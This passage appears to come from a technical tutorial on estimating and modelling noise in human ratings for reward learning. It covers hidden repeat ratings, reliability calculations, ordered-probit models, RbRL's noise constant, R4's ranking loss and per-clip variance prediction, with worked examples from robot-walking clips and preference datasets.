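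Five labelled classes seem a reasonable starting point, although some people in the study by Kharyal and colleagues chose as many as 12. White and colleagues warn that uneven use of the classes can hurt reward learning. A pilot session can reveal uneven use before the main data collection. If people put nearly every clip into two of the five classes, the experimenter can reword the labels or show more varied clips.

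### Hiding repeats in the queue

To measure rating noise, the experimenter has to show people the same clip again without telling them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They also recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and showing the repeat in a different session if possible. In their example, 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250.

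For clips of a walking robot, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Choose the repeats at random from early, middle and late training. Choosing clips whose first rating looked odd would exaggerate the noise.
2. Slip them into the queue with nothing to mark them as repeats, and leave the question and labels unchanged.
3. Put a different clip before each repeat, so that the influence of the previous clip varies. For comparisons, swap the left and right clips half the time.
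4. Reword the question for a separate set of repeats.
5. Give all the raters some clips in common.
6. Record the rater, the time, the wording and the position of every clip in the queue.

With about 420 ratings in a half-hour session, a 5% repeat rate gives 21 repeats. If a clip is repeated after 20 others, less than a minute and a half has passed, and a rater may well remember a spectacular fall for that long, so a gap of a day or more is safer.

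A reworded question should keep the same criteria as the original. Ghafouri and colleagues regard "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as the same question. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a second criterion. For the robot, "How well did it walk?" could become "How good was its walking?", but "How well and how fast did it walk?" would add speed as a criterion.

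The plain repeats provide a baseline for the reworded ones. If the mean squared difference between ratings is 0.8 for plain repeats and 1.1 for reworded ones, the new wording accounts for the extra 0.3. Without the plain repeats, an experimenter might attribute the whole 1.1 to wording.

More expensive checks can be worthwhile for important datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having the same people rate 20–30% of the items again after one or two weeks, and interviewing 10 to 20 of the raters about how they understood the labels. The interviews can reveal differences in how people interpret a label, which repeat ratings miss.

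### From repeats to reliability

Suppose a group of people rates walking clips from 0 to 4, and the variance of all their ratings is 1.6. We can model each rating as the rater's settled opinion of the clip plus a random error with variance σ². When the same person rates a clip twice, their opinion cancels out, so the two ratings differ only by the difference between the errors. If the errors are independent, the mean squared difference is 2σ².

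If the mean squared difference is 0.8, the noise variance is therefore 0.4. The remaining 1.2 of the total comes from settled opinions. Reliability is the share of the variance that does not come from noise:

$$\frac{1.6-0.4}{1.6}=0.75.$$

Averaging four independent ratings by the same person divides the noise variance by four, to 0.1. The reliability of the average is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.1), or about 0.92.

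Part of the difference between repeats may be rater drift. If the mean squared difference is 0.8 and second ratings are 0.4 lower on average, drift accounts for 0.4² = 0.16 of it. The noise variance is then (0.8 − 0.16)/2 = 0.32.

Memory, by contrast, can make the noise look smaller than it is, because a rater who remembers calling a clip "good" may repeat the label along with its error. If the errors in the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, half the noise variance cancels out of the difference. The true noise variance would then be 0.8 rather than the estimated 0.4, and the true reliability 0.50 rather than 0.75.

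The clips that several people rated show how much of the settled opinion the group shares. Suppose that two different people's ratings of the same clip have a mean squared difference of 1.4. Half of this, 0.7, is the variance from rating noise (0.4) and from lasting differences between people (0.3), such as leniency or a taste for speed. The rest of the total variance, 0.9, comes from differences between clips that the whole group sees. The table gives the reliability of each clip's average for three ways of collecting ratings.

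| Ratings per clip | If the same people rated again | If new people rated |
|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| One person, four times | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Four people, once each | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Asking one person four times makes sense if the robot should please that person. If it should please people in general, asking four people once each takes the same number of ratings and works better. The experimenter still needs some repeat ratings from the same person to know how much of the 0.7 is noise.

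Reliability also depends on how much the clips differ in quality. Late in training, when every clip shows a competent walk, the total variance might fall to 0.8. With the same noise variance of 0.4, reliability drops to 0.50, though the raters are as consistent as before. A report of reliability should therefore include the noise variance.

Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's noise. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an estimated noise variance of 0.4 from 20 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.83. With the total variance held at 1.6, this corresponds to a reliability between 0.48 and 0.85. Twenty people with 20 repeats each provide 400 pairs, enough to estimate the group's average noise to within about 15%, but too few to rank the individuals with much confidence.

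A simpler approach counts two ratings as consistent if they are close enough. For a five-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest accepting a difference of one point. However, someone choosing labels uniformly at random would pass this test 52% of the time with five labels and 78% of the time with three. The mean squared difference uses the size of every gap between ratings and needs no cut-off.

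Researchers have used repeated ratings to study recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on people's scores. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked people to rate the same films again and found root-mean-square differences of 0.557 to 0.8156. If the errors are independent, dividing by √2 gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.6 stars for a single rating. People usually rate films from memory, so they may forget some of their impression between ratings, or remember the score they gave. Both effects may be weaker for someone who has just watched a two-second clip.

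### When people choose twice

For two-way choices, consistency is the share of repeated pairs on which a person gives the same answer. Let q be the chance that someone gives their usual answer. They answer the same way twice either by giving the usual answer both times or by giving the unusual one both times, so the agreement A is

$$A=q^2+(1-q)^2, \qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If someone who judges each pair twice gives the same answer 68% of the time, the probability q that any one judgment matches their usual answer is (1 + √0.36)/2 = 0.80. If they judged each pair three times, the majority would match their usual answer about 90% of the time. These figures assume that the answers are independent and that q is the same for every pair.

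The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a rater has a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and flips a coin on the other 64%. Agreement is then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is again 68%. Collecting three judgements per pair would be unnecessary for the firm preferences and would not resolve the coin flips. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter needs to repeat each pair several times, or at least ask how strong the preference is.

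A test-retest study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants how strongly they preferred one answer to another. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, and the researchers generated two answers to each, one using stored information about the person. Participants rated either answer as slightly or much better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

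The ten raters preferred the same answer both times on 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). They did so on 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer much better (73.9%), and on 17 of the 29 where their first preference was slight (58.6%). This difference is in the expected direction, since weak preferences should be less stable. But the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, even before accounting for the small number of raters.

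The formula also fits this study imperfectly because it assumes a two-way choice. Someone who preferred an answer at first could call the two equal the second time, so the 24 disagreements may include such ties as well as reversals. Treating the task as a two-way choice gives q = 0.80, with a range of about 0.69 to 0.88 from sampling error alone. The 68.0% agreement is still far below the roughly 90% we would expect if the only noise were the 10% random answers that Christiano and colleagues assume.

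*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its reward model's 72.8% accuracy with the 73.9% agreement on strong preferences, and describes the model as approaching human consistency. But a model can predict one noisy answer more accurately than two noisy answers agree. Agreement of 73.9% implies that people give their usual answer about 85% of the time (q ≈ 0.85), so a model that knew everyone's usual answer would be right that often. The reward model may therefore have much more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

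### Consistency in existing datasets

Most datasets contain few deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had happened to score two similar items. They searched PRISM, where people scored replies from language models, and PluriHarms, where people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to a language model would be. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

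Neither figure measures rating noise alone. The PRISM search compared prompts, but people had scored the replies. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, so different scores in the other 71 may reflect differences between the replies rather than inconsistent rating.

The PRISM rate also depends on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check with a much larger pool, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) differed by at least 15 points at the same similarity threshold. The rate stayed between 54.0% and 55.0% as the threshold rose from loosely similar prompts to exact matches. If small differences between prompts caused most of these gaps, the rate should have fallen as the prompts matched more closely. Differences between the replies are a likely explanation for the gaps.

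Ghafouri and colleagues found that 44 of the 136 pairs were exact repeats, with the same prompt, reply and language model. The average gap was 35 points. However, all 44 came from a list of pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so they show that large inconsistencies happen but not how often. Forty-four would be alarming among 60 exact repeats but might be occasional slips among 1,000. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no opinion, 14 a preference made on the spot, 4 a misunderstanding or careless reading, and 1 a real but unsettled view. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

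The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, one prompt asked for something more harmful than the other, so a person could be right to rate them differently. For example, people scored a request for personal details about school pupils 23 points higher on average than a question about how the school records grades.

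One researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be essentially the same request in different words. Among the 281 ratings of these pairs, 70.8% differed by at most 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30, and 16.7% by more than 30. Someone scoring at random would differ by more than 15 points about 72% of the time, so these raters were far from random. Consistency also varied by subject, with gaps above 30 points in 5% of cases for two questions about the education of bank executives and 24% for two requests about overriding a reactor's safety systems.

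In the reactor pair, the average score was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. Independent errors would largely cancel in an average over 91 people, so most of this 15-point gap must come from the wording. Raters may have been right to treat the two requests differently, or the phrasing may have misled many of them in the same way. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so we can't measure how much the same people's ratings would have varied on one fixed wording.

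Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. They again measured consistency without repeat ratings, dividing the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected if the same person's scores were grouped at random. A careful rater who distinguishes mild from severe requests within a theme could therefore look inconsistent.

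Some verdicts would flip no matter which raters were removed. The simulations took the majority vote of five raters, and with so few votes, replacing one rater can change a close verdict. Removing the same number of raters at random would show how many flips to expect by chance. If the consistency scores had come from hidden repeats, the same comparison could test whether removing noisy raters changes verdicts more than removing other raters does.

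## Fitting one model of noise to all the ratings

A reward model fitted to human ratings has to allow for their inconsistency. The simplest assumption is that the amount of noise is the same for every clip and every rater. Statisticians built models of this kind for survey answers long before anyone trained robots on ratings. Those models are useful to compare with RbRL, which uses its own formula.

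### A hidden value cut by boundaries

In an ordered-probit model, the rater forms an impression of each clip. The impression is a number, equal to the clip's value plus a normally distributed error. Boundaries divide the number line into classes, and the rater reports the class that the impression falls into. If the clip's value is R, the error has a standard deviation of s, and class i lies between boundaries bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁, then

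$$P(i)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_{i+1}-R}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_i-R}{s}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The lowest class has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.

Suppose clips are worth between 0 and 1, and boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 separate the five labels from "very bad" to "very good". With s = 0.10, a clip worth 0.5 gets "ok" 68% of the time, "bad" and "good" 16% each, and the two extreme labels about 0.1% each. With s = 0.20, "ok" falls to 38%, "bad" and "good" rise to 24% each, and the two extreme labels rise to 7% each.

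The error has the same size for every clip, but some clips get more variable ratings than others. With s = 0.10, a clip worth 0.6 is on the boundary between "ok" and "good" and gets each label equally often. A clip worth 0.9, in the middle of the top class, gets "very good" 84% of the time, because an upward error cannot change its label. The model therefore reproduces some of the accuracy people show at the ends of a scale, without an extra parameter.

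A single value also links the classes. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which uses this model for ratings of language models, points out that one rating of 5 also makes a 4 more likely. It would not do so in a model with a separate probability for every class. The link helps most when each item has few ratings.

The formula doesn't fix the scale of R, because doubling R, the boundaries and s together leaves every probability unchanged. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation* fixes the scale by setting s to 1. In these units, the example clip has an R of 5, the boundaries are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a more consistent rater would have boundaries further apart.

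*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a problem that can arise when training fits both the rewards and the boundaries. The paper uses the ordered-logit model, which replaces the normal error with a logistic one of similar shape. If every training example already falls in its correct class, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Under the probit version, a clip in the middle of a class that extends one standard deviation either way has a loss of 0.38, which falls to 0.05 if the scale is doubled and 0.003 if it is tripled. Training can therefore keep increasing the scale without limit, and the fitted model treats the raters as closer and closer to perfectly consistent.

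Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalising large boundaries, so the fitted noise depends partly on the strength of the penalty. A flexible network that has memorised its training ratings will make raters look consistent even if they aren't, so their noise should be estimated from ratings kept out of training or from hidden repeats.

Learning the boundaries helps when raters use the labels too generously or too harshly, because moving the boundaries can undo a systematic shift. Afsharrad and colleagues trained language reward models on comparisons with seven degrees of preference. When they shifted labels by one level, even across the whole training set, the average score on a standard test stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, against 0.843 with the original labels. When they replaced labels at random, performance held up with a quarter of the labels replaced and then declined. Moving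 the boundaries cannot recover a label that has no connection with the item.

Roboticists have used similar models with the noise set by hand. *POLAR* (2022) uses one noise constant for ordered labels and makes it larger than the constant for comparisons, because earlier work had found scores less reliable. In *ROIAL* (2020), three people walked in a powered exoskeleton, and the algorithm usually predicted their labels to within one class. *ROIAL* still lists the high noise in those labels as a limitation and suggests that it may depend on the user's experience and the order of the gaits, neither of which one constant can represent.

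### How RbRL computes the probabilities

RbRL starts with a reward model's predicted return for each rated segment. White and colleagues rescale these returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$R=\frac{\text{return}-\text{lowest return}}{\text{highest return}-\text{lowest return}}.$$

Suppose a rater labels eight clips of a walking robot "bad", "neutral" or "good", and the reward model predicts returns of −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The normalised returns are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.

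The program then places the boundaries so that the number of predicted returns in each class equals the number of times the rater used that label. If the rater used "bad" four times, "neutral" twice and "good" twice, the first boundary goes halfway between the fourth and fifth returns, at 0.45. The second goes halfway between the sixth and seventh, at 0.75. The outer boundaries are always 0 and 1.

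This step sets the boundaries using only the number of labels in each class, so they would be the same even if the four lowest predictions belonged to clips that the rater called "good", as may happen early in training. The loss has to correct the order of the predictions. Matching the counts lets the boundaries adapt to a rater's leniency, because the boundary for "good" is lower for someone who uses that label more often.

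Finally, RbRL gives class i the probability

$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}.$$

The product in the exponent is negative when R lies between the two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them. The class that contains R therefore always has the highest probability. The constant k, which White and colleagues describe as modelling the noisiness of human labels, sets how much higher that probability is than the others. They choose k before training, so the ratings do not determine it.

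With k = 30, the clip with a normalised return of 0.5 gets probabilities of 0.24 for "bad", 0.75 for "neutral" and 0.01 for "good". The cross-entropy loss is 0.29 if the rater called it "neutral" and 4.42 if the rater called it "good", in which case training will push the clip's return up.

### What the noise constant means

The effect of k is easier to see with five equally wide classes, which White and colleagues use with k = 30 to illustrate their formula. A clip in the middle of the scale has R = 0.5, and the product in the exponent is −0.01 for "ok", 0.03 for each neighbour and 0.15 for each extreme. With k = 30, the exponentials are 1.350, 0.407 and 0.011. Dividing each by their total over the five classes, 2.185, gives the third row of the table. The last column is the variance of the rating, with the labels numbered from 0 to 4.

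| k | "ok" | "bad" and "good", each | "very bad" and "very good", each | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.232 | 0.127 | 1.48 |
| 30 | 0.618 | 0.186 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.965 | 0.018 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |

A rater who picked labels at random would have a variance of 2, so k = 1 describes someone whose labels barely depend on the clip. With k = 100, the rater almost always gives the same clip the same label. An experimenter with ratings of hidden repeats could use the last column to choose k. The earlier example of repeated ratings gave a noise variance of 0.4, which corresponds to a k of about 30 for clips in the middle of a five-class scale.

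That value would not carry over to a different scale. To see why, take two neighbouring classes, i and i + 1, and divide their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and the two exponents share the factor R − bᵢ₊₁. The logarithm of the ratio, or log-odds, is

$$\log\frac{Q(i+1)}{Q(i)}=k\,(b_{i+2}-b_i)\,(R-b_{i+1}).$$

The log-odds are zero at the boundary between the two classes and change linearly with the return. The slope is k times the combined width of the two classes. With two classes, the combined width is always 1, so k = 30 gives a slope of 30. With five equal classes, the combined width is 0.4, so the same k gives a slope of 12.

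The same k therefore describes an almost noiseless rater on a two-class scale and a noisy one on a five-class scale. For a clip in the middle of a class, the rater gives the expected label 99.9% of the time with two classes and 62% with five. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a wide class leaves more room for error. A fairer comparison is how often the rater puts a clip 0.1 above a boundary on the correct side. Under RbRL, this happens 95% of the time with two classes and 81% with five. For an ordered-probit rater with s = 0.10, the rate would be 84% on either scale, because adding labels doesn't change the error in the rater's impression of the clip.

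To imitate this one rater, RbRL would need a k of about 17 with two classes and 37 with five. The number of classes matters less as equal classes become narrower. With ten classes and k = 30, the rater puts the clip on the correct side 79% of the time, close to the figure for five classes. Still, someone who compares a two-class scale with a five-class one at a fixed k is also comparing two assumptions about noise.

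Classes of unequal width have a similar effect within a single scale. If the three classes cover 0 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, k = 30 gives a slope of 27 at the first boundary and 6 at the second. The model therefore treats the rater as precise when separating "bad" from "neutral" and imprecise when separating "neutral" from "good". These slopes come from the gaps between predicted returns and the count of each label, not from the rater's consistency.

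Because of the normalisation, a change in the reward model's prediction for one clip can make the rater look much less precise about another. In the example with eight clips, suppose the highest predicted return rises from 8 to 18 while the other seven stay the same. The boundaries move to 0.225 and 0.375. For a clip whose original return is one unit above the first boundary, the odds of "neutral" against "bad" fall from about 9.5 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1.

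### Where each class is most likely

White and colleagues also say that the probability of a class peaks when the return is halfway between its boundaries and falls steadily on either side. This is exactly true for "ok" in the five-class example, where the scale is symmetric around the class. It is nearly true for "good", which runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and peaks at about 0.702 when k = 30, but it is false for the two end classes.

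At a return of 0.9, the midpoint of "very good", that label has a probability of 0.76. At a return of 1.0 the probability is 0.92, because moving up takes the clip further from every other class. "Very bad" likewise peaks at 0. The slope of the loss gives the general rule. For a clip that the rater put in class c,

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dR}=2k\Big(\sum_j Q(j)\,m_j-m_c\Big),$$

where m is the midpoint of a class. The sum is the average midpoint, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Training raises the return while this average is below the midpoint of the rated class, and lowers it while the average is above. The class is most likely where the two are equal, if they ever are. For an end class they never are, since no average of the midpoints can be more extreme than the outermost one.

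A small k moves more of the peaks to the ends. With k = 1 and five equal classes, the probabilities are close to uniform at every return and the average midpoint stays near 0.5. "Good" and "very good" are then both most likely at a return of 1. Training pushes the returns of both kinds of clip up, about twice as hard for "very good", and pushes the returns of "bad" and "very bad" clips down. The loss moves each return up or down according to how far its label lies from the middle, rather than fitting it into an interval. That may be enough to train a good policy, because policy training depends on which behaviour is better and does not use the class probabilities.

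### Tuning k

*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested k at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 on three simulated robots, with two classes and with six. With the standard formula, k = 1 gave the highest average reward in four of the six settings, and the paper recommends values near 1. For the walker with two classes, the reward was 923 at k = 1 and 839 at k = 10. With six classes, it stayed between 912 and 931 for all five values of k.

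A program computed all the ratings from the true reward, so they contained no noise. If k measured only human noise, the largest value should have worked best. While a reward model cannot yet predict the true reward, even perfect labels will have some variation it cannot explain, which could favour a moderate k. But k = 1, which implies near-random ratings, did well on labels with no randomness. In these tests, k seems to have acted mainly as a training setting.

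The evidence for k = 1 is also thin. If k made no difference, one of the five values would still win at least four of the six settings about 8% of the time. The paper includes an accidental check on how much chance matters, because it also tests a second formula,

$$Q(i)\propto e^{-k(R-m_i)^2}.$$

This formula measures the distance from the class midpoint. Expanding the square shows that it differs from the standard formula only by a factor that depends on the width of the class. If all the classes are equally wide, the factor cancels and the formulas are identical. At k = 0.1, the factor changes a class's weight by at most 2.5%, whatever the widths. Yet at that setting, the four-legged robot with six classes earned a reported 228 ± 228 with the standard formula and 615 ± 164 with the midpoint formula. Nearly all of that gap must come from variation between runs, and most of the differences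 between values of k are smaller than this gap.

No value of k represents lapses of attention well. With five equal classes and k = 30, a clip at the midpoint of "very bad" has about a 4 in a billion chance of being labelled "very good". One such slip adds 19.5 to the loss, as much as 72 correct labels of similar clips. Lowering k would make the slip more probable, but it would also assume that the rater is vague about everything. Christiano and colleagues dealt with lapses separately by assuming that some answers are random.

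In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error. Their formula has no k, which is the same as setting k to 1. For a label with predicted probability P, the loss is 2(1 − P), so it never exceeds 2. In the example above, the slip would add about as much loss as four correct labels, instead of 72.

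Luu and colleagues had tried assuming that a fixed share of labels was random, but found this ineffective. They suspect that the share is hard to estimate when there are several classes. Their labels came from Gemini, a model that interprets images and text, and its mistakes may not resemble a tired person's. The bounded loss also limits how much a rare clip can change the reward model when its label is surprising but correct.

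Luu and colleagues found another weakness in the boundaries, which arises when the program normalises returns within a small batch of clips. Early training produces mostly "bad" clips, so some batches contain only that label. Setting the boundaries to match the label counts then assigns the whole range of returns to "bad". They fixed this by including clips from every class in each batch.

### Ranking the clips instead

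The ranking method of Kharyal and colleagues, called R4 (short for Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), avoids boundaries altogether. For one clip from each of the n classes, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\text{rank}_i-\text{label}_i)^2.$$

Suppose a fall is labelled "bad" (0), a shuffle "neutral" (1) and a steady walk "good" (2). If the reward model predicts returns of 4, 3 and 9, their ranks, counting from 0 for the lowest, are 1, 0 and 2, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Predictions of 3, 4 and 9 would give a loss of zero, as would 3, 4 and 400. R4 therefore requires neither the distances between classes nor a value for k.

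Ordinary ranks are awkward to train on because they change in jumps. Raising the shuffle's return from 3 to 3.5 leaves it in last place, so the loss stays the same even though the change was in the right direction. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually when two returns are close. A smoothing setting controls how gradual the change is, but more smoothing makes the ranks less accurate. On a double-pendulum balancing task, 83% of runs with smoothing between 0.065 and 1 learned successfully.

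Kharyal and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, R4's loss is smallest for exactly those reward functions that put every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower class. The true reward is always among them, and no other loss could narrow the set further without more assumptions. The three assumptions are that the rater sorts the clips by true return without noise, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that soft ranks equal ordinary ranks. The last can be relaxed to allow an error of up to 0.45 of a rank with three classes and up to 0.39 with five.

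They also show that RbRL offers no such guarantee, because its loss favours particular returns within each class. The slope of the loss shows that the favoured return is usually not at the midpoint or a boundary, where their proof places it, but their conclusion still holds. For example, two clips that both deserve a rating of "good" may have true returns of 0.62 and 0.78, and RbRL penalises a reward model for giving them different returns.

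R4's guarantee is limited, because many reward functions with the lowest possible loss still rank the "good" clips in the wrong order among themselves, or give absurd rewards to behaviour that nobody rated. Which of the lowest-loss functions is learned depends on the network and its training.

### When the labels are wrong

An appendix by Kharyal and colleagues drops the assumption of perfect labels. If a clip's label varies at random around an average μ, the expected squared gap between its rank r and its label is

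$$(r-\mu)^2+\text{variance of the label}.$$

The reward model cannot change the second term, so the best rank for each clip is its average rating. Two clips stay in the correct order as long as the better one has the higher average. Suppose a careless rater labels a steady walk "good" 70% of the time and "bad" 30% of the time. The walk's average is 1.4, which is still higher than the average for a shuffle that is always rated "neutral". The order would reverse only if the rater labeled the walk "bad" more than half the time.

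The appendix leaves out how R4 samples clips. R4 draws one clip from each *observed* class, so a mislabeled clip is drawn as a member of the wrong class. A rare class appears in every batch however few clips it has, so mistakes in it carry extra weight.

An invented set of 100 clips from early in training shows how much this can matter. Ninety clips show falls. The rater labels 81 of them "bad" and, through lapses, 9 "good". The other ten show shuffles, and the rater labels 8 of them "neutral" and 2 "bad". The average rating is 0.2 for falls and 0.8 for shuffles, so by the appendix's reasoning, shuffles should end up above falls.

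However, every batch has to include a clip labelled "good", and all nine clips with that label are falls. The table compares the average loss of two reward models, one that ranks every shuffle above every fall and one that does the reverse. The calculation assumes that neither model can distinguish the mislabelled falls from the other falls, so each model ranks two clips of the same kind in either order equally often.

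| Clips labelled "bad", "neutral" and "good" | Share of batches | Loss with shuffles on top | Loss with falls on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall, shuffle, fall | 97.6% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Shuffle, shuffle, fall | 2.4% | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| All batches | 100% | 1.36 | 1.31 |

The wrong order has the lower loss, even though the average ratings are clearly in the right order. Adding just one clip of a real walk, labelled "good" and ranked at the top by both models, gives the correct order the lower loss again. The risk of this failure is greatest before the agent has produced any good behaviour, when every "good" label is a mistake.

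Kharyal and colleagues tested R4's tolerance of noise on the double pendulum by moving a share of the synthetic labels up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of its labels moved did about as well as RbRL with 10% moved. The result is impressive, but moving labels by one class in either direction mostly leaves the average label unchanged, and the appendix says R4 can handle that kind of noise. Lapses from one end of the scale to the other would be a harder test, as would a rater whose errors all go the same way. Refitting k for each noise level might also help RbRL close some of the gap.

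### Ratings from eight people

The strongest evidence for R4 comes from the study in which eight people chose their own rating classes. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that should touch a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward. Participants could replay a clip, skip it, or add a new lowest label if they saw a worse clip. The researchers drew 100 ratings per person for each task, trained five reward models on them with each method, and trained a new agent on every reward model.

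| Task | R4 | RbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, average final return | −27.65 | −44.62 |
| Hopper, average final return | 1,410 | 724 |

Higher is better on both tasks, and the paper reports a p-value of about 0.005 for each. But the averages, spreads and test statistic published for Reacher fit a comparison of about five values per method, not seven participants, so it is unclear how well that test accounts for differences between people.

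The ranking loss may not explain the whole difference, because R4 also samples from every class in every batch, including labels that some participants gave only once. RbRL's loss adds up all the ratings, so the most common labels dominate. In a separate Reacher experiment with synthetic ratings, Kharyal and colleagues gave both methods equal numbers of clips from each class, and R4 still reached −19.91 against −39.13 for RbRL. This suggests that the ranking loss contributes something beyond balanced sampling. With synthetic ratings on two tasks for a four-legged robot, though, the final returns of the two methods did not differ significantly.

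Balanced sampling also makes R4 depend heavily on the rarest labels. If a participant rated only one clip "excellent", that clip is in every batch, even if the rating was a misclick.

When participants gave different labels to clips with similar built-in returns, the reason may be that the built-in reward measures something other than what they were rating. If so, using the spread in labels to set k or s would treat real differences between the clips as noise. At every step, Reacher's reward subtracts the arm's distance from the target and a penalty for large torques. An arm that starts far away, glides to the target and stays there can earn the same return as one that starts close and keeps overshooting. Participants were instructed to favour slow, controlled movement and time spent near the target, so someone who followed the instructions would rate the first arm's clip higher every time.

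An experimenter who treated this difference as noise would lower k and train the reward model to ignore what the participants were asked to judge. The study's returns have the same limitation, because they measure how well an agent scores on the built-in reward, and a participant might prefer a different agent.

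## Letting the noise differ between segments and raters

Hidden repeats may show that a rater is inconsistent about stumbles but never about falls, or that one rater contradicts themselves twice as often as another. No single noise constant fits such data, so the experimenter can let the noise vary by clip, by rater or by both. But a more flexible model may treat its own poor predictions, or one rater's unusual taste, as noise.

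### A variance for every clip

For clips, the usual change is to give the reward model a second output. It then predicts the mean rating μ of a clip x and also the variance σ² of the ratings around that mean. If the ratings scatter normally, the loss for a rating y is the one from Kendall and Gal, with a variance that depends on the clip:

$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x).$$

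An error adds less to the loss where the predicted variance is large. The second term grows with the variance, so predicting a huge variance for every clip does not minimize the loss.

Suppose the model misses the ratings of two clips by 0.8 of a class each. It predicts a variance of 0.1 for a steady walk and 1.0 for a walk with a stumble. The steady walk has a loss of 3.20 − 1.15 = 2.05, and the stumble has a loss of 0.32. Training corrects each mean in proportion to the error divided by the variance, which is 8 for the steady walk and 0.8 for the stumble. The same error counts ten times as much for the steady walk. That is reasonable if ratings of stumbles are noisier, because one rating of a stumble is then weak evidence of the average rating.

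### A large variance in place of a good fit

The model can also lower the loss without correcting the mean. Raising the steady walk's variance to 0.64, which equals the squared error, lowers the loss from 2.05 to 0.28 but leaves the prediction as wrong as before. It also shrinks the correction to the mean from 8 to 1.25, so the error becomes harder to remove.

In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine curve with almost no noise. After 10 million updates with the Gaussian loss, the network still missed part of the curve and predicted a large variance there. With plain squared error, it fitted the whole curve in about 100,000 updates.

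Once the variance matches the squared error, the correction to the mean is 1 divided by the error. A point with an error of 0.1 gets a correction of 10, and a point with an error of 1 gets a correction of 1, so training concentrates on the points that the network already fits. When predicting how an object slides, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected points were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions. In reward learning, training could also neglect the first few clips of real walking, since they are rare and look unlike the rest.

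To fix this, they multiply each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treat this factor as a constant during training. With β = 0.5, the corrections for the two clips above become 2.5 and 0.8 instead of 8 and 0.8. With β = 1, both are 0.8, as with squared error, but the model still learns a variance. On the sliding task, the prediction error was 0.0192 with the original loss and 0.0064 with β = 0.5.

Plain squared error reached 0.0068 on that task, and it was the most accurate method or statistically tied for most accurate on all 12 standard regression datasets. Someone who needs only the mean therefore has little reason to predict a variance. Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the variance, described the spread of the data better than the normal distribution on most of these datasets, but it did not make the predicted means more accurate.

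Hidden repeats can check the fitted variance because they measure rating noise without using the model's mean. If the model predicts a variance of 1.0 for stumbles and the variance across repeats averages 0.3, most of the predicted variance comes from a poor fit or from differences between raters.

Predicting which items will divide people is hard even with plenty of data. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried this in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, using three collections of online comments rated for offensiveness, hate or toxicity. The predicted and observed variances had rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45, and the predictions clustered in the middle of the range. Part of the problem is that the observed variances are noisy. With five ratings and normal errors, an estimated variance has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance, so even a perfect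 prediction would match the estimate poorly.

### Learning from the spread of answers

A variance also cannot show whether raters are vaguely unsure or firmly split. Zhang and Çöltekin measure a split with an opposition index,

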